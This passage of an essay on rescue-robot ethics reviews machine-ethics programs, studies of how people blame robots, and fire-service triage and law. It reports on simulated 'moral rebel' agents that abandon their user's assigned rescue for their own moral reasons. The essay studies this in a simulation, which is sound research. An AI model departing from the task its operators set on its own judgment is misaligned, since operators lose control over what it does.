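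Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* classifies this kind of robot as consequentialist because it estimates the results of its actions. The failed runs are not evidence against consequentialism, since losing both stand-ins is the worst result by the robot's own scores. The robot needed to finish one rescue, but nothing in its program favored continuing the one it had started.

### Later versions of the robot

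A second version ran on humanoid Nao robots. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), it tested only a sample of the possible actions. It scored each by how close humans and the robot would come to danger and how close the robot would come to its goal, then chose the action with the highest weighted total. Sampling reduces computation but does not prevent the robot from switching between two people in equal danger.

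Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used a strict order of priority to choose a robot's moves. Their program first keeps only the moves that are least dangerous for humans. Among those, it keeps the moves least dangerous for the robot, and then chooses the one that brings the robot nearest to its goal. If the program had added up weighted scores for each move, enough progress towards the goal could have outweighed a small danger to a human, depending on the weights.

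The researchers tested the program on a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. Two simulated humans each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The researchers used model checking, in which software examines every possible run of a program instead of a sample. They proved that a human never fell into the hole if the robot had detected the danger and had a safe path to that person.

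Even so, one of the two humans fell into the hole with probability 0.71875, while the other never did. The robot could not detect that anyone was in danger until the humans had moved, so it always moved first to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. This put the hole between the robot and one of the humans. The program looked only one move ahead, so it could not avoid a position from which it would be unable to help.

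The proof was correct, but it covered only how the robot chooses among the moves available at each moment. A fire service would also need to know how often its robot ends up with no good move. In the Rescue case, a robot that waits at the wrong end of a corridor may already be too late to save the people in Room B before any moral rule applies.

Winfield compares his robot's rule to Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to allow a human to come to harm. In the Fire case, that law forbids both options. The program that Dennis and colleagues built would still choose one, because it adds up the danger to all the humans without distinguishing between injuring someone and failing to help. If it weighted each death by its probability, flooding would score 10 and holding back would score 4 × 0.7 × 10 = 28, so it would flood.

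Another program ranked a robot's options by Asimov's laws themselves. Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* how model checking covered every possible ranking of two or three options. It confirmed that the robot broke the third law, which protects the robot, only when every alternative broke one of the first two. They point out that the check shows only that the program follows its rules. It doesn't show whether the people affected would want those rules.

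### Ranked concerns for an aircraft

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed a program for an unmanned aircraft that ranks the things the aircraft should avoid by how serious they are. Normally the aircraft follows the rules of the air. If it has no suitable plan, or its plan isn't working, it asks a route planner for alternatives. The planner labels each alternative with the concerns it might violate. The aircraft then picks the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If plans tie on their worst violations, it compares their less serious ones.

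In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land.

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), rule against flying below 500 feet (2), the aircraft itself (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), rule against flying below 500 feet (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), rule against flying below 500 feet (2) |

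The aircraft lands on the road because landing in the field with people would be the worst violation of the rules, and landing in the field with power lines would endanger objects on the ground as well as infrastructure. In another scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. It turns left into the runway lights because a member of staff is on the right and a manned aircraft is straight ahead.

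In a third scenario, with another aircraft on a collision course, the researchers used model checking to prove that the program never violated a concern when an untried plan would have caused only less serious violations. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) note in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that the program chooses the most ethical available plan only "to the best of its beliefs". If its sensors miss someone in a field, the aircraft may land on them without contradicting the proof.

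The program checks whether a plan violates a concern, but not how badly. A field with one person in it and a field with fifty would get the same label. In the Rescue case, leaving one person to die and leaving four would count as equally bad. A designer could correct this by listing each person as a separate concern, since the program picks plans with fewer violations of the same rank. The program also gives a slight risk of hitting someone the same label as a near certainty.

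Ranks also cannot represent a threshold. Suppose a designer gives killing a rank of 5 and leaving people to die a rank of 4. The robot in the Fire case will then leave the gas off even if there are a thousand people in Room B. If the designer swaps the ranks, the robot will gas the person in Room A even when one person in Room B faces only a slight risk. Few people on either side of the debate would accept both the rule and its results.

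The aircraft shows that a ranked list of prohibitions is not especially hard to program, although Robohub suggests that a deontological robot is much harder to design than a consequentialist one. Describing an action so that a program can check it against the prohibitions is harder. The aircraft's program avoids this difficulty by relying on the planner's labels.

### The Fire case in HERA

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, wrote software that judges the same situation by several moral principles. They installed it in a robot called IMMANUEL, which can explain its verdicts to people. A designer gives the software a list of actions and consequences, the causal links between them, what the agent intends by each action, and a number for how good or bad each consequence is. Lindner and colleagues define three principles in detail:

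- The utilitarian principle permits the action with the highest total value.
- The Pareto principle permits an action unless some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none.
- The principle of double effect uses the traditional conditions, including the one that no bad consequence may be a means to a good one.

To test whether one event is a means to another, the software removes the first event from the model and checks whether the second still happens. For example, a care robot might falsely tell an old man that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthier. Without the false belief he would not have exercised, so the belief is a means to his health. Double effect therefore forbids the lie, while the utilitarian principle permits it.

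Their model of the trolley problem also fits the Fire case if the numbers are changed. In these models a consequence either happens or does not, and every value is a whole number, so the simplest method is to multiply the expected deaths by ten and enter the result. The death of the person in A is worth −10 and their survival +10. The harm to the people in B is worth −28 and preventing it +28.

Flooding then has a total value of −10 + 28 = 18, and holding back has 10 − 28 = −18. The utilitarian principle permits flooding and forbids holding back. The Pareto principle permits both, since each option is worse for somebody.

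Double effect permits flooding too. The total is positive, and the death in A is not a means of saving the people in B, because they are still safe when the software removes that death from the model. The principle gives no verdict on holding back because, in these models, inaction never directly causes anything.

All three principles therefore permit flooding. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an action acceptable under several principles may be acceptable to more people. In the Fire case this agreement is misleading, because none of the three principles forbids killing. HERA also includes a do-no-harm principle, which would presumably forbid using the gas.

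The verdict can change if the designer describes the gas in more detail, by adding the loss of oxygen in Room A to the model as a separate consequence. This loss both stops the fire and kills the person. If its value is 0, the verdict stays the same. But the designer might give it a value of −1, because it is bad to lose the air one is breathing. The loss of oxygen keeps the fire from reaching the people in Room B, so something bad is now a means to something good, and double effect forbids flooding.

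| Principle | Flood Room A | Flood Room A, if losing oxygen counts as a harm | Leave the gas off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | No verdict |

The total value of flooding has fallen by only one point, from 18 to 17, but this reverses the verdict of double effect. The designer has built into the model, perhaps without noticing, an answer to how close a harm must be to the means before it counts as intended, and the software only applies that answer.

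HERA can also represent a version in which the person in A will die anyway. Lindner and colleagues describe an overloaded boat that will sink with four people aboard unless the crew throws the heaviest one into the sea. That person dies either way, so throwing them overboard makes nobody worse off, and the Pareto principle forbids the crew to do nothing. If the fire were certain to kill all five people, the same reasoning would forbid the robot to leave the gas off. The principle is stricter than Foot's view, which was only that it would be reasonable for her trapped cavers to use the dynamite.

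If the person in A has a 95% chance of dying anyway, the designer has to decide whether to enter their death as certain. The Pareto principle requires the gas if the death is certain, but permits either option if it is not. A designer who rounds 95% up to 100% to keep the model simple therefore makes the gas mandatory, even though the person had a 5% chance of surviving without it.

### The house that would not evacuate

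Dennis and Fisher found a similar problem by accident while using Juno, a new implementation of HERA, to apply double effect in a smart home. In their scenario, a fire breaks out at night, and the house can turn on the lights, try to evacuate the residents, do both or do neither. The residents can leave only if they can see. In the model, their safety has a value of +10 and the lights being on has a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

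Turning on the lights and evacuating the house had a total value of 9, but the program ruled it out. Having the lights on was on the list of bad consequences, and it was a means of getting people to safety. Double effect does not allow a bad consequence, however small, to be a means to a good one.

This result is hard to defend, and it shows that a principle may change a lot when it is written as a formula. Philosophers discussing double effect have serious harms in mind, such as deaths and injuries, but the formula treats an electricity bill the same way as a death because both are negative numbers. A designer could avoid this by applying the condition only to serious harms, but would then need to decide which harms are serious.

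Dennis and Fisher recommend testing such programs on scenarios with a clear right answer, such as whether the house always evacuates its residents in a fire. Some engineers hope to avoid mistakes by asking the people affected to approve a robot's values before anyone uses it, but that might not have caught the mistake in this model. Many people would have approved it, since it is reasonable to prefer saving electricity and to treat saving lives as far more important. They might not have noticed that the two preferences together would leave the residents in a burning house.

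The researchers who built Juno at first disagreed about how to correct the model. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. Having the lights on is then neutral, using electricity is a side effect, and the program permits the evacuation.

A designer could use the same correction to permit the gas. If the model treats the loss of oxygen as neutral and the person's suffocation as a separate consequence of it, the suffocation becomes a side effect and double effect permits flooding again. The correction seems obviously right for the lights and suspicious for the gas, but the software can't distinguish the two cases. A fire service that wanted to use double effect should decide how to describe consequences before it sees what those descriptions permit. Otherwise, someone who already favours flooding can build the model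 to permit it.

### Five simulated rescuers

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares several rules in a simulated search and rescue. It defines a moral rebel as a program that departs from its assigned task for a moral reason. The user assigns the program one victim to rescue, and the program may come across others on the way.

The researchers ran five programs, which they call agents, on the same 1,000 random maps. Each map had 20 by 20 cells, five victims, five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells, and a safe place in one corner. An agent could carry two victims at a time and had to reach each victim within 45 units of time. An ordinary move took one unit. Moving into a hazardous cell took six units in one condition and one unit in the other, but counted as breaking a rule in both.

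The agents that could stop for extra victims looked for them within five cells and scored the situation with this formula:

score = 100 × rescued + 50 × being carried − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

An agent stopped for another victim if picking them up would raise the score. The table shows how the agents differed and how often they completed the assigned rescue when hazards added no time.

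| Agent | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazards | Assigned rescue succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | 0.633 |
| Deontic | No | Yes | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | Once at most, and only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time | Yes | 0.811 |

When crossing hazards did take extra time, the amoral agent's success rate fell to 0.726, while the deontic and dutiful agents stayed at 0.813 and 0.812. The amoral agent took the shortest route, even where crossing a hazard was slower than going round it. The utilitarian agent had the lowest success rate of the five.

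These results don't show that avoiding hazards is the better moral policy. Without the time penalty, the amoral agent never failed, since it had 45 units of time and no two cells on the map are more than 38 moves apart. The deontic agent still failed in about 19% of runs. Most of these failures probably happened because it tries not to enter hazard zones, which cover up to 80 of the 400 cells. If victims are spread evenly, up to 20% of the assigned victims are in these zones.

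The utilitarian agent did badly because it looked only one rescue ahead. Suppose it is on its way to the assigned victim and finds another victim five moves away. Picking up that victim adds 50 points and the moves subtract 5, so the agent turns aside to gain 45. It does not consider that the assigned victim may die because of the delay, which would subtract 100 points. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues illustrate this with a map on which the agent turns aside for Sheila and so fails to reach John in time. The dutiful agent rescues John first and then has time to rescue Max.

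A utilitarian would count John's death as well. With the same information and abilities, a program that compared every complete route by the number of people rescued would rescue at least as many as any of these five agents. The utilitarian agent also ignores extra victims in hazardous cells, even when entering those cells takes no extra time. Its poor score therefore reflects flaws in this program and does not refute utilitarianism.

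Even utilitarians have a reason to prefer the dutiful agent. When hazards added no time, the dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.540 victims per map and the utilitarian-deontic agent rescued 1.361, a difference of 179 people over the 1,000 maps. When hazards added time, the dutiful agent rescued more victims on average than any other agent. A program that cannot plan far ahead may save more people if it must finish what it starts. Winfield's rescuer needed a similar rule, because it lost both stand-ins when it kept switching between them.

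The experiment does not show whether a robot should obey a constraint against killing. The deontic agent's rule forbids it from entering hazardous cells, but entering them harms nobody except perhaps the robot. All five victims are already in danger, and no agent kills one of them to save another, so the simulation resembles the Rescue case rather than the Fire case. Few defenders of constraints would leave someone in a burning room to obey this rule, especially in the condition where crossing the hazard carries no penalty.

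The dutiful agent also treats its assignment as absolute. Suppose an operator sends it to the person in Room A, and on the way it detects four people in Room B. It can stop for someone else only if it can still complete the assigned rescue, and in the Rescue case it cannot. It would go to Room A and let the four die, and it would do the same if there were forty. The test maps could not reveal this problem because the agent could carry only two victims at a time and considered the extra ones individually. A designer could keep the benefit of commitment by letting the robot abandon its assignment only when a complete alternative plan would save more people, then having it keep to the new plan unless the facts changed again.

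## What people expect a rescue robot to do

Few people have encountered a rescue robot, so psychologists study what the public wants from one by describing an emergency and asking for a judgement. In most of these experiments, some participants read about a robot and others read the same story about a human. If the two groups answer differently, designers cannot assume that people expect the same of robots as they do of firefighters.

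### Blame in the coal mine

Several experiments use a story about a coal mine. Four miners are in a train that has lost its brakes, and they will die when it hits a wall. A repairman, or in other versions a repair robot, can switch the train onto a side rail, where it will kill a miner who is working with a headset on.

Malle and colleagues published their first results with this story in 2015. As Sundvall and colleagues summarise them, people blamed the man more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot about equally for either decision. When asked separately whether the decision was wrong, people judged the man more harshly for diverting the train and the robot more harshly for not diverting it.

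Malle and Scheutz describe three further experiments in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016). Each participant read about one decision and moved a slider between no blame and the most blame possible. Most also saw a drawing of whoever made the decision. One robot looked mechanical and another looked human, although the story described them in the same words. The first experiment had 633 participants and the third had 423. In the third, the four could be saved only by dropping a heavy cart onto the track, not by diverting the train.

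| Average blame | For acting | For doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human, first experiment | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| Mechanical robot, first experiment | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Human, third experiment | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Mechanical robot, third experiment | 33.6 | 38.7 |

This pattern did not appear in the second experiment, which was the largest, with 941 participants. People blamed the mechanical robot more for acting than for not acting, just as they did the human.

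Even the successful experiments leave room for doubt. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in twenty. The contrast between the human and the mechanical robot was significant in the first experiment (p = 0.014) but not in the third (p = 0.08). Malle and Scheutz conclude that people judge a human-looking robot much as they judge a human, but their direct comparison of the human-looking and mechanical robots in the first experiment found no significant difference (p = 0.11).

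The contrast in the first experiment also depended on wording. It appeared when the story described switching the train onto the side rail but disappeared when the story described directing the train toward the single miner, though the action and the deaths were the same.

Blame also does not reliably predict which robot people would want to work with. In the first experiment, participants rated agents who diverted the train as more trustworthy, reliable and intelligent, including the human, whom they blamed more for diverting it.

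### What later studies confirmed

Participants in the early studies were all American. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared Japanese and American participants in two experiments and found similar patterns of blame. Both groups judged a robot more harshly than a human for failing to intervene.

Malle and colleagues returned to the dilemma in 2025 with thirteen studies. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, report that people in these studies held humans and robots to similar norms but blamed a human less than a robot for doing nothing. The finding that has lasted is therefore narrower than the original one. People seem to excuse a human who cannot bring himself to act, but not a robot, perhaps because they can imagine being in the human's position.

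People can still expect different things of robots and humans when the victim's death is a means of saving the others. Chen and Xie cite a 2023 paper by Chu and Liu in which more people thought a robot should sacrifice the victim in such cases than thought a human should. When the death was a side effect, people expected much the same of both. The death in the Fire case is a side effect of the gas, so these results suggest the public would want the same decision from a robot as from a firefighter.

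They do not show which decision that would be, because someone who accepts Thomson's distinction between redirecting a threat and creating one could approve of diverting the train and still object to the gas.

One explanation for the difference in blame comes from more than 80 experiments summarised in *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022). People tended to judge machines by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. A repairman who leaves the switch alone may mean no harm, which counts in his favour. If people judge the robot's inaction only by its result, they see four deaths instead of one.

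### The fisherman and the drunken boaters

Sundvall and colleagues used a story with no killing in it. On a cold autumn day, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three fall into the water and drift apart. A lifeguard, either human or robot, sees the crash and has time to save the fisherman or the two boaters, but not both.

The team carried out eight studies. In seven, they randomly assigned a total of 3,752 participants to different versions, and the eighth was an open web survey. The table gives some results as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

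| Study | Participants | What changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 216 | Human or robot lifeguard | People approved more of a robot that saved the fisherman (*d* = 0.60), with no significant preference for a human (*d* = 0.17) |
| 2a | 186 | An android that thinks for itself and a simple drone | The android got less approval than the others for saving the boaters (*d* = 0.37) |
| 2b | 266 | A simple android and a drone that thinks for itself | People wanted both robots to save the fisherman (*d* = 0.61 and 0.46), with no significant preference for a human |
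| 2c | 446 | One boater instead of two, of high or low social status | A strong preference for the fisherman, with no significant difference between robots and humans |
| 3 | About 19,000 | A web survey about a robot, with drink or engine failure as the cause | A strong preference for the fisherman disappeared when nobody was at fault |
| 4a | 912 | Either the fisherman or the boaters were drunk | The android got less approval than a human for saving one drunk person over two sober ones (*d* = 0.25) |
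| 4b | 811 | Study 4a repeated in Czech | The same result (*d* = 0.26) |
| 5 | 915 | Everyone was drunk or everyone was sober | People preferred saving two, and the android got less approval than a human for saving one (*d* = 0.26) |

On a seven-point approval scale, participants in Study 1 gave the robot about one point more for saving the fisherman than for saving the two boaters. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31 points, which could easily be chance. The participants were mostly young and came from student mailing lists, but later studies used visitors to a Helsinki library, English speakers online and Czech volunteers.

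Fault affected the ratings much more than the number of people saved. In the web survey, the average rating was 6.32 out of 7 for saving the sober fisherman and 2.94 for saving the drunk boaters. When an engine failure had caused the crash, the ratings were 4.93 for saving the fisherman and 5.10 for saving the boaters, a difference of only 0.17 points. The survey was open to anyone who visited a Finnish broadcaster's website, and everyone saw the questions in the same order, which may have weakened the preference for saving two.

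In Study 5, participants clearly preferred that the robot rescue two people rather than one when all three were equally innocent or equally at fault. Participants in the earlier studies therefore preferred saving the fisherman because he was innocent, not because they rejected the idea that a robot should save more lives.

Study 5 also helps explain how people's judgments of robots and humans differ. The android scored about half a point lower than the human when it saved only one person, but the two scores did not differ significantly when it saved two. In Studies 4a and 4b, the android did worst when it saved one drunk fisherman and left two sober boaters to drown, a choice that is hard to defend on any of the usual grounds. People seem to hold robots and humans to broadly the same standards, but to forgive humans more readily for falling short.

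Sundvall and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may sympathise with a lifeguard who has to make a terrible choice, or remember that he is risking his own life. They may also think that a service needs a good reason to send a robot instead of a person, and that a bad decision undermines that reason.

Whether a robot or a human makes the decision affects people's approval much less than fault does. Across the randomised studies, robots received slightly less approval overall, mostly for their unpopular decisions. In one pooled analysis, fault mattered more for robots than for humans, but this difference was not significant in another statistical model. Designers can therefore be much more confident that the public cares about fault than that it cares more about fault when a robot decides.

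### Why the option of doing nothing matters

In the coal mine scenario, the robot must divert the train to save four people, but doing nothing spares the single miner. Participants who want it to divert the train may care about the number of lives saved, or they may simply dislike a rescue robot that does nothing. Sundvall and colleagues suggest that an idle robot makes people wonder why anyone gave it the job. Similarly, people who accept a repairman's decision not to divert the train may believe in a moral rule against killing, or they may only be forgiving him for freezing.

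The lifeguard story removes this ambiguity because both options are rescues. People still judged the robot more harshly than the human for saving one person instead of two, so a dislike of idle robots cannot fully explain the difference.

However, when these studies removed inaction as an option, they also removed the killing. The lifeguard harms nobody, so the studies provide evidence about the Rescue case but little about the Fire case. The choice was also between saving two people and saving one, and Sundvall and colleagues accept that the numbers might matter more with five against one.

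A better test for the Fire case would compare it with a reversed version, in which someone has already released the gas by mistake and the robot can close the valve. Doing nothing would then save the four people in Room B, and acting would save the person in Room A. The pair of answers would reveal more than either answer alone:

- Someone who wants the robot to save the four in both versions probably cares most about the numbers.
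- Someone who wants the robot to act in both versions may just dislike idle robots.
- Someone who wants the robot to do nothing in both versions may accept the distinction between doing and allowing harm, or may prefer robots not to interfere.

The third answer would still need a follow-up question, but researchers could at least distinguish people who want fewer deaths from people who just want the robot to act.

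### Fairness when help is scarce

A 2025 paper by Kneer and Viehoff suggests that people do not always want machines to be more utilitarian than humans. Chen and Xie report that when resources were scarce, people were more likely to prefer fairness to the greatest total welfare if an AI system, rather than a human, was deciding. If this holds for rescues, the public might be more willing to let a robot choose whom to save by lottery than to let a fire crew do so.

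That would go well beyond the evidence. "Fairness" can mean equal chances, equal shares or priority for whoever is worst off, and a robot might go to a different room depending on which is meant. A person who wants an AI system to share out a scarce drug fairly has not agreed that a robot should toss a coin between one life and four. Study 5 suggests the opposite, since most of the disapproval of the android came when it saved the smaller number.

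### When people think about the engineers

A robot in a story often seems to make up its own mind. Chen and Xie tested whether reminding people that somebody has programmed or trained the robot changes their judgements. They used the coal mine story with 1,002 adults in the United States, chosen to resemble the population in sex, age and ethnicity.

Each participant read one of four versions. One was about a repairman and another about a repair robot. A third added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. The fourth kept that detail but asked what the engineers should program the robot to do. Participants said whether diverting the train was morally permissible and whether it should happen.

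| Whom participants judged | Permissible to divert | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

A majority favoured diverting the train in every version. The robot's 5.6-point lead over the repairman on the second question was not significant (p = 0.14), so this experiment gives no clear evidence that people want a robot to behave differently from a man. The wording may have contributed. Chen and Xie describe the action as directing the train toward the single miner, the same phrase that removed the difference in Malle and Scheutz's first experiment.

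The reminder about engineers had a clearer effect. Support for diverting the train was 10.4 points lower for the programmed robot than for the plain robot (p = 0.008), and 13.4 points lower when participants judged the engineers (p = 0.001). Compared with the repairman, support was only 4.8 points lower for the programmed robot (p = 0.23) and 7.8 points lower for the engineers (p = 0.058), and neither difference was significant. On whether diverting the train was permissible, the programmed robot scored significantly lower than both the repairman and the plain robot, while the results for the engineers were borderline.

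People are probably less willing to approve the sacrifice when they think about who programmed the robot than when they imagine it acting alone. It is less certain that they hold engineers to a stricter standard than they hold a repairman. With only about 250 readers for each version, each percentage could be off by about six points in either direction.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may find programming a robot worse than making a single tragic choice because it turns that choice into a standing policy, much as some people object to the gas because the killing would be premeditated. Or they may object to letting a machine decide at all. The written answers give some support to both explanations. Chen and Xie had a language model sort the answers by type of reasoning, and it classed 17.3% of those about the plain robot as based on duties or rules, compared with 26.7% of those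 about the engineers. About one in eight people who read about the programmed robot objected mainly that robots should not make such decisions. These figures are tentative because the researchers had not planned this analysis.

People's knowledge of AI did not predict their answers. If that holds more widely, teaching people how a rescue robot works may not make them more willing to let it sacrifice someone.

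The versions that mention engineers are more realistic for a fire service, because after a death, investigators and reporters would soon ask who wrote the robot's rule. A survey that leaves out the engineers may overestimate how much support the service would have.

### Whether people want a machine to decide

Asking which way a robot should send the train assumes that the robot will decide. Bigman and Gray examined that assumption in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). Across nine studies, they found that people were averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. They attribute this partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. Sundvall and colleagues add that the aversion did not depend on the type of decision or its outcome.

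Many participants in the coal mine experiments had the same doubts. Between 23% and 35.5% of participants in Malle and Scheutz's three experiments explicitly refused to treat the machines as something people could blame. Some set the slider to zero, which made people in general look more lenient towards robots than they were.

This aversion is consistent with the finding that 78.7% said the robot should divert the train. A person can think that a robot at the switch should save the four and also that nobody should have put a robot there. Someone who wants an operator to control the gas could still say what the robot should do if contact fails. The 78.7% figure measures opinion on what the robot should do, so a service could not use it to show that people support giving robots the decision.

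People may be happier with a robot as an adviser. Sundvall and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Starr, Malle and Williams in which people found a robot adviser more trustworthy and reliable when it recommended sacrificing one person to save more. In the same study, people blamed a robot adviser more than a human one for recommending that nobody intervene. A robot adviser leaves the decision with a person, but Holbrook and colleagues found that the person may give the advice too much weight.

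### What public opinion can justify

Surveys are most useful for predicting whether people will accept a robot. Malle and Scheutz argue that public perceptions will determine which robots people accept and where. This matters even to someone who thinks the public is wrong, because distrust of a robot could lead to deaths. The rule utilitarian's case for a ban on killing relies on the same concern.

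The existing experiments give only indirect evidence about how common such distrust would be, because they asked people what they thought of a story and nobody had to decide whether to open the door to a robot. A rescue service could learn more from an evacuation drill in which some residents know that the robot may flood an occupied room and others know that it never will.

Surveys are much weaker evidence of what is right. Chen and Xie accept that such data cannot establish moral truths, but think it can help identify considerations that designers should take into account. If 90% of people approved of flooding Room A, the person inside would still have the same claim not to be killed. A defender of constraints could say that the majority was mistaken, and a utilitarian could say the same if 90% objected.

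One argument for giving the majority more weight assumes that people judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. If 1,000 people judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority is almost certain to be wrong. The experiments also suggest that people's mistakes are not independent, because one change of phrase can shift a whole group's answers in the same direction.

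Some things that influence people's answers plainly have no moral importance. In Study 2c, participants learned from a single word whether the motorboater had high or low status. They approved more of saving the fisherman when the boater seemed rich (*d* = 0.26). This slight rise in approval is not a good reason for a fire service to program its robots to leave rich people behind.

It is also unclear which answer a designer should follow. People's judgements depend on whether they are thinking about a human, a robot or its engineers, and on which question they are asked. Of the 333 participants who told Chen and Xie that diverting the train was impermissible, 89 also said that it should happen. These 89 may have been confused, or they may have seen the case as a true dilemma. A robot can divert the train, but it cannot also act on the judgement that doing so is wrong.

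A better, political reason to listen to the public is that residents pay for the fire service and face the danger, so they should have a say in its rules whether or not they are good judges of ethics. But a short online survey of paid volunteers is a poor substitute for a public decision. Residents need to know the alternatives, hear the objections and be able to hold somebody responsible for the result. Even a fair vote would not amount to consent from the person in Room A, who may have voted against the gas.

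Rescue services would be most tempted to follow the surveys on fault, and doing so would cause the most harm there. The preference for saving innocent victims is one of the largest effects in this research. But the story tells participants who was drunk and who caused the crash, while a robot at a real fire would have to guess. Approval of a robot that saves the innocent is therefore no evidence that people would approve of one that sometimes abandons an innocent person because it wrongly suspects them. Researchers could test this by telling participants that the robot identifies the guilty party correctly only 70% of the time. Until someone does, a service that ignores fault should expect anger when its robot saves a drunk driver, and should explain its reasons beforehand.

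## What law and emergency practice already decide

A fire service can use existing law and emergency practice, rather than surveys, to decide what a robot should do. Fire crews and medics already follow rules about whom to help first, and courts have considered whether anyone may kill one person to save others. The rules on whom to help first mostly favour going to Room B in the Rescue case. In the Fire case, German constitutional law and English criminal law both weigh heavily against releasing the gas, although nobody wrote either with a robot in mind.

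### How fire services set priorities

Fire services start ranking emergencies before a crew sets out. *Prioritise higher-priority incidents during periods of multiple incidents*, guidance from Britain's National Fire Chiefs Council, notes that some dispatch systems let staff rank incidents with a risk to life above less serious ones. People set these priorities in advance and the software applies them, much as a robot would apply priorities set by its designer. But the software ranks types of incident, so if two house fires both count as a risk to life, the ranking does not put a fire with four people trapped above a fire with one.

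American firefighting courses commonly teach an order for rescuing people inside a building. Crews first help the people in most danger, then the largest group, then everyone else in the fire area, and finally people in places the fire may reach later. In the Rescue case, all five people are in equal danger, so the robot would follow the second step and go to Room B.

This order works well when a crew can eventually reach everybody, because the people in less danger can wait. It works less well when the crew can make only one rescue. Suppose one person has a 0.9 chance of dying without help, and four people elsewhere each have a 0.3 chance. Rescuing the one prevents 0.9 expected deaths, and rescuing the four prevents 1.2. An experienced officer might see that the usual order doesn't save the most people in this case, but a robot that applied it literally would go to the one person.

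Fire services also limit the risks that crews take. Under a widely taught principle, firefighters may risk a lot for a life they can still save, a little for property, and nothing for lives or property already lost. NFCC's archived manual *Operations* (2023) explains that British fire authorities have a legal duty to protect their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable". The same duty covers other people whom the service's work may affect, which would include the person in Room A, but it does not settle whether saving the four could justify the gas.

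Limits on the risks that crews may take apply least well to robots. Because losing a robot costs only money, a service can send one into a building that it would order a crew to leave. Robots may therefore face the Rescue case in fires where no firefighter would have been inside to make the choice.

Crews sometimes give up part of a building to keep the fire out of the rest. This differs from the Fire case because commanders normally give up rooms that they believe are empty, or where they think nobody can still be alive, whereas the person in Room A is alive and safe. Carbon dioxide systems can kill, so in rooms where people work, engineers normally fit them with an alarm, a delay that gives people time to leave, and a valve that locks the gas off during maintenance. A designer who followed the same practice would have the robot block the release whenever it detected somebody in Room A.

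### Triage after a disaster

START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, is a widely used protocol that a hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, developed in the 1980s. A responder spends less than a minute on each casualty:

1. Ask everyone who can walk to move to a separate area, and tag them green, for minor injuries.
2. Check whether each remaining casualty is breathing. If not, open the airway. Tag the casualty red, for immediate treatment, if breathing starts, and black, for dead or beyond help, if it doesn't.
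3. Tag anyone taking more than 30 breaths a minute red.
4. Tag anyone with no pulse at the wrist red. Some versions instead test whether colour takes more than two seconds to return to a pressed fingernail.
5. Give a simple instruction. Tag anyone who can't follow it red, and everyone else yellow, which means treatment can wait.

The black tag is the clearest example of triage aimed at saving the most lives. On an ordinary day, a medic would usually try to resuscitate someone who had just stopped breathing, but after a disaster, the same minutes could save several other people.

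Other features work more like constraints. The responder does not consider age, occupation or fault, so a drunk driver and the person he hit get the same tag if their breathing, pulse and responses are the same. Someone who cares only about the number of survivors could also accept this, because asking about them takes time. More importantly, triage only rations help. A medic may leave a black-tagged casualty untreated but may not injure one casualty to treat others. START therefore does not support a robot flooding Room A.

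START is not a complete maximising rule either. If two red-tagged casualties had a 90% and a 10% chance of survival, their tags would not show who should get the only place in an ambulance. It also sorts individuals, not rooms. If all five people in the Rescue case had red tags, a medic would go to Room B because of the general aim of saving lives, not any of the five steps.

A robot could also change the results of START without anyone intending it. The second step requires touching the casualty, which DARPA's rules barred the machines in its competition from doing. A robot that can't open an airway would tag some people black whom a medic could have revived. It should instead report that the person is not breathing and that nobody has yet tried to open the airway.

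### Hijacked aircraft and human dignity

In January 2003, an armed man hijacked a private aircraft, circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The man, who was confused and acting alone, landed after the authorities met his demands. This incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Germany to pass an Aviation Security Act in 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use to kill people, if there was no other way to stop it. Only the defence minister or a deputy could give the order, and the armed forces first had to try to warn and reroute the plane.

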